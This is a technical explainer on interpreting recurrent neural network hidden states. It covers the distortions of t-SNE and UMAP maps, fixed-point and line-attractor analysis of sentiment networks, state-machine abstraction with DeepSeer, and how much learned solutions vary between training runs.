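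They checked this pattern against the network's full states. Linear probes predicted the direction of reach better from late states than from early ones, and a measure of the total information about the direction also ranked late states higher. However, late in training, the network did about equally badly when given only the early or only the late part of the input, and much better when given both. The direction is evidently clearest in the late states, but those states depend on evidence from the whole sequence.

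To compare projections, Xie and colleagues measured what fraction of each point's five nearest neighbours stayed among its five nearest on the map:

| Projection | Other units at the same time step | Same unit at other time steps |
|---|---|---|
| MM-PHATE | 0.621 | 0.794 |
| t-SNE | 0.440 | 0.685 |
| PCA | 0.417 | 0.709 |
| UMAP | 0.291 | 0.749 |

With 20 units, choosing five neighbours at random would score about 0.26 in the first column, so UMAP kept almost none of this structure. MM-PHATE has a clear lead, but the test suits it well because its links connect exactly these two kinds of neighbours. Another older method, locally linear embedding, scored slightly higher in the second column, at 0.812.

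In a second LSTM, which recognised human activities from smartphone sensors, the late time steps also contracted during training, but validation accuracy improved. The spread of units on the map therefore has no fixed meaning, and other measurements are needed to tell whether a contraction is good or bad.

Maps of training can also show each input as a point. Cantareira, Etemad and Paulovich (2020), in *Exploring Neural Network Hidden Layer Activity Using Vector Fields*, followed the same inputs across epochs or layers and drew arrows to show the general flow. Separate t-SNE or UMAP maps may arrange the same data differently, so a point can move even when the network has not changed. To reduce this, Cantareira et al. added a penalty to UMAP's objective for moving a point away from its average position across all the maps. The penalty makes the maps comparable, but it also reduces movement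 that reflects real changes in the network.

### How t-SNE changes gaps and clusters

t-SNE can assign very different probabilities to two neighbours that are almost equally far from a state, because the probabilities depend on differences between squared distances. Suppose the neighbours are at distances 1 and 2, and 2σ_i² is 1. Their weights are exp(−1) and exp(−4), which gives the nearer neighbour 95 per cent of the probability. Adding 100 to both squared distances gives the almost equal distances 10.05 and 10.20. Both weights gain a factor of exp(−100), which cancels, so the nearer neighbour still has 95 per cent.

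Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this to prove that data with strong clusters and data with almost none can produce identical maps. They also altered real measurements of 2,638 cells until the clusters were barely separated, and the map looked almost the same. The order of each cell's neighbours was the same in both versions of the data, so the map correctly showed which cells were nearest to each other but could not show how much nearer they were than the rest.

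t-SNE can also draw very different maps of nearly identical data. In one experiment, 200 points started out equally far apart, and changing their squared distances by no more than about 1 per cent produced strikingly different maps, depending on the changes. Vectors with many dimensions often have nearly equal distances between them, so this could affect large hidden states too.

A more direct problem for trajectories is that t-SNE can turn a small step into a long jump on the map. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) mapped 500 points from two overlapping groups, which t-SNE separated. They then moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other and calculated its best position on the map. Between 47 and 48 per cent of the way, that position jumped across the gap between the groups. A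 long line in a map of film reviews may likewise reflect only a small change in the state across such a gap.

With a low perplexity, t-SNE also broke the groups into many small clusters that did not exist in the data. Liu and colleagues offer a score for each kind of distortion and recommend raising the perplexity at least until the score for false clusters stops falling steeply. In *FUnc-SNE* (2025), a continuous S-shaped sheet tore in different places at different perplexities, mostly where the data were sparse. A gap in a map of states could therefore mark a place that few test sequences reached.

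t-SNE also represents unusual states poorly. Bergam and colleagues proved that it cannot show a point as extremely far from all the others, however far away the point is in the original data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept them mostly apart. Smith and colleagues were looking for departures from a normal path, so PCA was a sensible choice for them.

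A single extra point can sometimes change the whole map. Bergam and colleagues added one point at the centre of 400 points that formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map. The added point became the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, because in so many dimensions nearly all points are closer to the centre than to each other. Liu and colleagues found that removing one point from several datasets changed the map by only about 3 to 7 per cent. The two results are compatible because Bergam and colleagues chose their point to disrupt the map. It is less clear whether a new sample of the same kind of data would give a similar map, and *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) describes this question as still poorly understood. For the film reviews, one could check by mapping a different hundred.

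### What two dimensions cannot hold

Better settings cannot remove every distortion. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) treats the data as a graph, with a link between every two neighbours. It proves that for the overwhelming majority of graphs, the number of dimensions a map needs to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart grows with the number of points. According to an older result that the paper cites, nearly all graphs with 1,000 points need at least 67 dimensions in Euclidean space if all neighbours must be closer than all non-neighbours.

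Unlike most graphs, however, the states of a trained network are not randomly arranged. Snoeck and colleagues list cycles and paths among the exceptions that need only a few dimensions. The loop of a square wave is a cycle, so it can fit in two dimensions with little loss, but we have no such reason to expect the states of a language model to fit.

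## Testing whether a map reflects the computation

Even an undistorted map shows only which states a network visited, and networks with very different memories can visit similar states. For example, a network might halve its old state at every step and then add a vector for the next word. If the words of film reviews differ mainly in how positive they are, this network's states will lie along a line from negative to positive. Yet ten steps after the network reads a word, only about 0.1 per cent of that word's effect remains. The states of a network that retained information about every word could form the same line. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher must examine the update rule as well as the states.

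### Fixed points and time constants

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Write F(h, x) for the state that follows h when the network reads x. Without input, h* is a fixed point if

```
h* = F(h*, 0)
```

In the two-unit bracket counter, W replaces both units with their average, so every state on the diagonal, where the two units are equal, is a fixed point. A state off the diagonal, such as (2, 0), moves to (1, 1) in one step and stays there. A line of fixed points that attracts the states around it is called a line attractor. A network can store a number as a position along this line, and the bracket counter stores depth this way.

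The update of a trained network is usually too complicated to solve in this way, but close to a fixed point it is almost linear. For a state that differs from h* by a small vector d,

```
F(h* + d, x) ≈ h* + J d + K x
```

J contains the rate at which each unit's new value changes with each unit's old value, and K contains the rate at which it changes with each input. An eigenvector of J is a direction in which J only stretches or shrinks a vector, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor. A deviation along an eigenvector is therefore multiplied by λ^k after k steps. It fades if λ is between 0 and 1, grows if λ is above 1, and persists if λ is exactly 1. λ can also be complex, and then the state rotates as it fades or grows.

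For a deviation that fades, the time constant is the number of steps after which 37 per cent of it remains:

```
τ = 1 / |ln |λ||
```

The natural logarithm of 0.9 is −0.105, so an eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a time constant of about 9.5 steps. For 0.99 the logarithm is −0.01005, and the time constant is about 99.5 steps. As with forget gates, a small change near 1 makes a large difference to memory:

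| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Remaining after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 steps | under 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 steps | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 steps | 84% |

The bracket counter has an eigenvalue of 1 for the depth and 0 for the letter mark. If both rows of W were (0.45, 0.45) instead of (0.5, 0.5), the depth eigenvalue would fall to 0.9. The record of an open bracket would then fade within a few dozen characters, and (0, 0) would be the network's only fixed point.

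### The line attractor in sentiment networks

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied this analysis to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and update gate RNNs, a related gated design. The three datasets were 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each of the 12 combinations of architecture and dataset, they analysed the network that performed best on validation data.

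Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. They ran 1,000 test reviews through it and projected the states with PCA. Two or three components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance, far more than in an untrained LSTM. On the map, each review's path starts near the centre and moves gradually towards one end if the review is positive and the other if it is negative. This suggests that the network adds up evidence, but the map can't show how long the effect of a word lasts.

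To find the fixed points, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started from states that the network had visited and adjusted each one to minimise the difference between h and F(h, 0). They found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. On the PCA map, these points formed a thin curve whose main direction matched the readout weights, which turn the final state into a prediction. A flat map could have hidden a more complicated shape, so they also fitted a curve to the points in the full state space. The points had much the same order along this curve as on the map.

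Fixed points found with zero input might have had little to do with how the network processes text, because zero input is not a word. The researchers got the same results when they used the average word vector, which was almost zero. When they cut off the input at random points, the hidden state almost stopped moving within a few steps.

The slowest direction at the fixed points had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by its end the slowest direction would still hold about 84 per cent of the first word's effect, and the next two about 17 per cent. The effect decays faster in the other directions, so only a few directions can carry information from the start of a review to its end.

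Maheswaranathan and colleagues then calculated how individual words push the state, which is the term K x in the approximation. Positive and negative words pushed it in opposite directions, while neutral words hardly moved it. But the immediate push can differ greatly from the part that the network remembers. After k more steps, the part that remains in the slowest direction is

```
λ^k (l · K x) r
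```

where r is the eigenvector described above, also called the right eigenvector, and l is the matching left eigenvector, which measures how much of a push the network will retain in the direction r.

For example, let J have the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). The fixed points lie along the axis of unit 1, with r = (1, 0) and l = (1, 0.5). A push of (0, 1) is at right angles to this line, but one step later the state has moved 0.5 along the line, and it stays there. A push of (1, −2) has a component of 1 along the line, but one step later the state is back where it started. A map showing only the immediate pushes would misrepresent the lasting effects of both words.

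In the sentiment networks, l · K x was close to zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative ones. The direction r ran along the line of fixed points. A word like "delicious" therefore moves the state to a neighbouring fixed point, and the state stays near that point until the next informative word.

The PCA map showed the line and the drift along it. The fixed-point analysis also shows how long the network holds its position on the line and how much of each word's effect on that position it retains. The line is aligned with the readout weights, so movement along it changes the prediction.

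### How much the line explains

Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised the LSTM around the nearest fixed point. This approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10 per cent, but the errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model they trained from scratch came within about 3 per cent of the LSTM. A linear network can therefore do most of the task, even though this linear approximation cannot adequately replace the LSTM.

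The mechanism amounts to counting positive and negative words, so it ignores their order and cannot handle "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that a further mechanism handles negation, because the gated networks were a few percentage points more accurate than a classifier that only counts words. Their accuracies support this mainly for Yelp, where the LSTM scored 95.05 per cent and the word-counting classifier 93.37. For the other two datasets, the accuracies give little reason to look for anything beyond counting. On IMDB, the word-counting classifier scored 88.53 per cent, which was better than all four networks.

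*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) followed up on the question of context, partly with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens only the next word and "not" negates the next four. A GRU trained on this task also had a line attractor, with an eigenvalue very close to 1. Activity along some other directions faded faster, and the study linked these directions to the short-lived effects of "extremely" and "not".

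The line appeared in nearly all the networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined, though the simple recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports, from earlier work, that networks that sort text into N categories have attractors shaped like an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex, which is a line for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. If the network that sorted Reuters articles into five topics follows this pattern, its attractor has four dimensions and no flat map could show it fully. This might be another reason the map and the class heatmap disagreed about some articles.

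### Grouping states into a finite state machine

A finite state machine has a limited number of states and moves from one to another as it reads each item of its input. For example, a machine that recognises strings with an even number of a's needs only two states, "even" and "odd", and each "a" switches between them. If a network's hidden states form clusters, one can treat each cluster as a state of such a machine and draw the network as a small diagram.

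DeepSeer, the tool by Wang and colleagues, does this for text classifiers. It records the hidden state after every word of the training data and reduces each state to 20 numbers with PCA. It then sorts the reduced states into 40 groups with a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as overlapping clouds. Dividing each axis into intervals, as an earlier method did, would create more than a million boxes with 20 axes, even with only two intervals per axis.

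In DeepSeer's diagram, each group is a circle. The circle's size shows how many inputs passed through the group, and its colour shows the group's most common prediction. Wider arrows between circles show more frequent transitions. Clicking a circle shows the group's typical words and phrases, such as "stupid" and "idiot" in a network that detects toxic comments. DeepSeer also colours each word of a sentence by the network's prediction at that point.

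Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeer with 28 graduate students who had some experience of machine learning. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input and scores each word by its importance. Each participant examined one of two GRUs with 256 units. One GRU identified insincere questions on Quora, and the other sorted news articles into four topics. After 30 minutes of exploration, participants had 10 minutes to explain five wrong predictions.

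| Result | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights into the network, all participants | 53 | 21 |
| Reasonable explanations of the five errors, per participant | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed for errors, per participant | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed for errors, per participant | 0.9 | 3.5 |

The differences were statistically significant. Neither group was noticeably faster, but DeepSeer's users reported more mental effort. One DeepSeer user noticed that the network classified an article as sport at "football", then moved to a state for world news at "UK" and stayed there. LIME could not have shown this, because it gives each word one score and does not show a sequence of states.

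It is less clear that the state machine was responsible for the advantage. All 14 DeepSeer users found the word-by-word predictions useful, and 11 found the state diagram useful, but the predictions don't require clustering. Two of the researchers also judged which explanations were correct by inspecting the hidden states and the training data. This may have favoured DeepSeer's users, who had more direct access to information about the hidden states. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing versions of DeepSeer with some features switched off to measure how much each contributes. They had tried to run LSTMVis and RNNVis on their networks, but both tools depended on outdated software.

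In a separate test, the abstracted model's predictions on test data matched the network's for 99.88 per cent of comments classified as toxic or non-toxic, 97.04 per cent of Quora questions and 85.59 per cent of news articles. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 92 per cent of the training comments were non-toxic. A model that always predicted "non-toxic" would also have matched the network most of the time. The result for news articles, which covered four topics, is more informative, and the abstracted model disagreed with the network on about one in seven of them.

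The abstraction also seems to consist only of the PCA projection and the groups, so it needs the original network to compute each hidden state. If so, the test measures how well the groups preserve the network's answers, but not whether the arrows between them could predict which group comes next.

### Testing clusters on languages with known states

Researchers have often assumed that hidden states form meaningful clusters. *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (2018), for example, plotted 400 hidden states from each of several networks with t-SNE, reported roughly ten clusters in most of the plots, and concluded that the states cluster. Such a plot is poor evidence, because t-SNE can show strong clusters when the data have almost no cluster structure. Running a network on real text is no better as a check, because nobody knows which states the network should have after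 half a sentence.

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues avoided this problem in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) by training networks on 59 artificial languages, each defined by a finite state machine with up to 12 states. They knew the machine's true state after every symbol, so they could label each hidden state with it. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and two kinds of simple recurrent network, in three sizes, on 50,000 strings of up to 15 symbols. Of the 1,416 networks, they kept the 1,350 that were at least 80 per cent accurate. Each network produced about 10,000 hidden states to cluster.

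They scored each cluster by its ambiguity. If a share p_q of the hidden states in a cluster belongs to the true state q, and the machine has m states, the ambiguity is

```
ambiguity = − sum over all q of p_q log_m(p_q)
```

For a machine with four states, a cluster scores 0 if it contains only one of them, 0.5 if it is divided equally between two, and 1 if it is divided equally among all four. Muškardin and colleagues scored a whole clustering by averaging its clusters' scores, giving larger clusters more weight.

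They first tested whether flat boundaries could separate the true states, using logistic regression trained on the correct labels. It separated them without error in 1,235 of the 1,350 networks (91 per cent). This is the same kind of evidence a linear probe gives. It doesn't show that the states form clusters, because a boundary can run through the middle of a dense cloud of points.

The main test used clustering methods that received no labels. One of these, k-means, assigns each hidden state to the nearest of a chosen number of cluster centres. It worked well only with at least four times as many clusters as the machine had states. With eight times as many, 58 per cent of the networks had only pure clusters. The average ambiguity was then only 0.018, but it was 0.67 in the worst network.

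The bracket counter shows why extra clusters can be necessary. At depth 1, the network is at (1, 1) after a bracket and at (2, 0) after a letter. Both states lead to the same future depths, but (2, 0) is as far from (1, 1) as it is from (3, 1), where the depth is 2. Distance alone can't show which of the two belongs with (2, 0). A clustering method that separates all the points avoids grouping (2, 0) with (3, 1), but then has two clusters for depth 1. Muškardin and colleagues found similar duplication in their trained networks. When the clusters were pure, the researchers could extract a machine with too many states and recover the original by merging the states that behaved alike.

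More clusters also make purity easier to achieve. Another method, mean shift, produced only pure clusters for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks at its finest setting. It found up to 1,500 clusters among about 2,500 hidden states, so many clusters must have contained just one or two states. A cluster with a single state is always pure. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their result, and the more moderate k-means figures are a better guide.

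GRUs formed the clearest clusters, and simple networks with an unbounded activation function in place of tanh formed the least clear. The clusters became less ambiguous during training as accuracy rose. In three networks that the researchers followed, the rank correlation between accuracy and ambiguity was between −0.87 and −0.96. Ambiguity stayed constant on strings of 100 to 200 symbols as long as the network remained accurate, whereas earlier researchers had found that clusters became unstable on longer strings.

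They also built simple networks by hand to follow a given machine exactly, added noise to the weights and retrained the networks. K-means with eight clusters per true state achieved perfect purity in 90 of the 95 networks that reached perfect accuracy. This is far better than 58 per cent, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of perfect accuracy.

These results moderately support the assumption behind DeepSeer. Clusters usually match meaningful states in small networks trained on languages that a finite machine can describe. No such machine is known for English, and because nobody can calculate the ambiguity of a news classifier's 40 groups, it is hard to judge whether 40 is too few. Even for their artificial languages, Muškardin and colleagues advise against relying on clusters alone in safety-critical uses.

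### Whether another network would give the same map

A network's random starting weights affect its hidden states, so a map of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task. The bracket counter and the alternative network that keeps the depth in its first unit have different line graphs, but this difference is harmless because both store the depth along a line of fixed points. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks on three tasks and found that the geometry of their states varied considerably with the architecture and the activation function, while the arrangement of their fixed points varied far less. This is a good reason to compare networks by their fixed points instead of by the shapes on their maps.

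Other studies have found deeper differences. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that, on several tasks, networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of types. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied 3,400 networks on four neuroscience tasks and report that networks with similar performance can differ strikingly in their internal workings.

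Sometimes only part of the solution varies between training runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) examined networks that learned to produce several rhythms. In every run, the units for one rhythm were largely independent of the others, but the relations among the units for the remaining rhythms changed from run to run. The paper recommends repeating the training to separate robust features from those that arise by chance in a single run.

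How much networks vary evidently depends on the task. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, with ten random starts at each of four scales of initial weights. On each task, all 40 reached essentially the same solution. In one task, the network has three input channels and must report whether the latest pulse on each was up or down. The ordinary networks stored the eight possible answers at eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube.

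They then trained more networks with a penalty if their activity could be used to predict an ordinary network's. These networks also learned the tasks, though usually not quite as well. Their states carried the information in oscillations rather than by resting at fixed points. In a task where a cue indicates which of two signals to add up, a linear probe could read the cue from the ordinary networks with high accuracy, but only a non-linear probe did comparably well on the first network trained with the penalty.

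Agreement among 40 networks therefore shows which solution ordinary training tends to find, but not that the task requires that solution. Similarly, the line attractor appeared in sentiment networks across several architectures and datasets, so it is a reasonable first guess about a new sentiment network, but that network's fixed points still need checking.

*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) describes solutions that would make a PCA map more misleading. A linear network receives one number and must output it after a delay. If the goal is to keep the weights small, the best solution is to hold the number as slowly fading activity along a single direction, much like a line attractor. If the goal is to keep the activity small, the network instead passes the number through a series of directions and amplifies it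 shortly before the output. In that case, the directions with the most variance are not the ones that most influence the output during the delay.

A chain of three units illustrates this. At each step, each unit passes ten times its value to the next and keeps nothing, and the output is the value of unit 3. An input of 0.01 to unit 1 becomes 0.1 in unit 2 and then 1 in unit 3. Unit 3 accounts for 99 per cent of the squared activity, so it would dominate a PCA map. But adding 0.01 to unit 1 at the first step doubles the output two steps later, while adding 0.01 to unit 3 at the first step does not change that output.

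Eigenvalues would not help here, because all three are zero. They describe how deviations eventually fade and can miss a signal that grows a hundredfold before it disappears. Qian and Pehlevan instead calculated how much a small push in each direction, at each moment of the delay, would change the output. The same calculation on a trained network would show whether the directions on its map are the ones that most affect its output.
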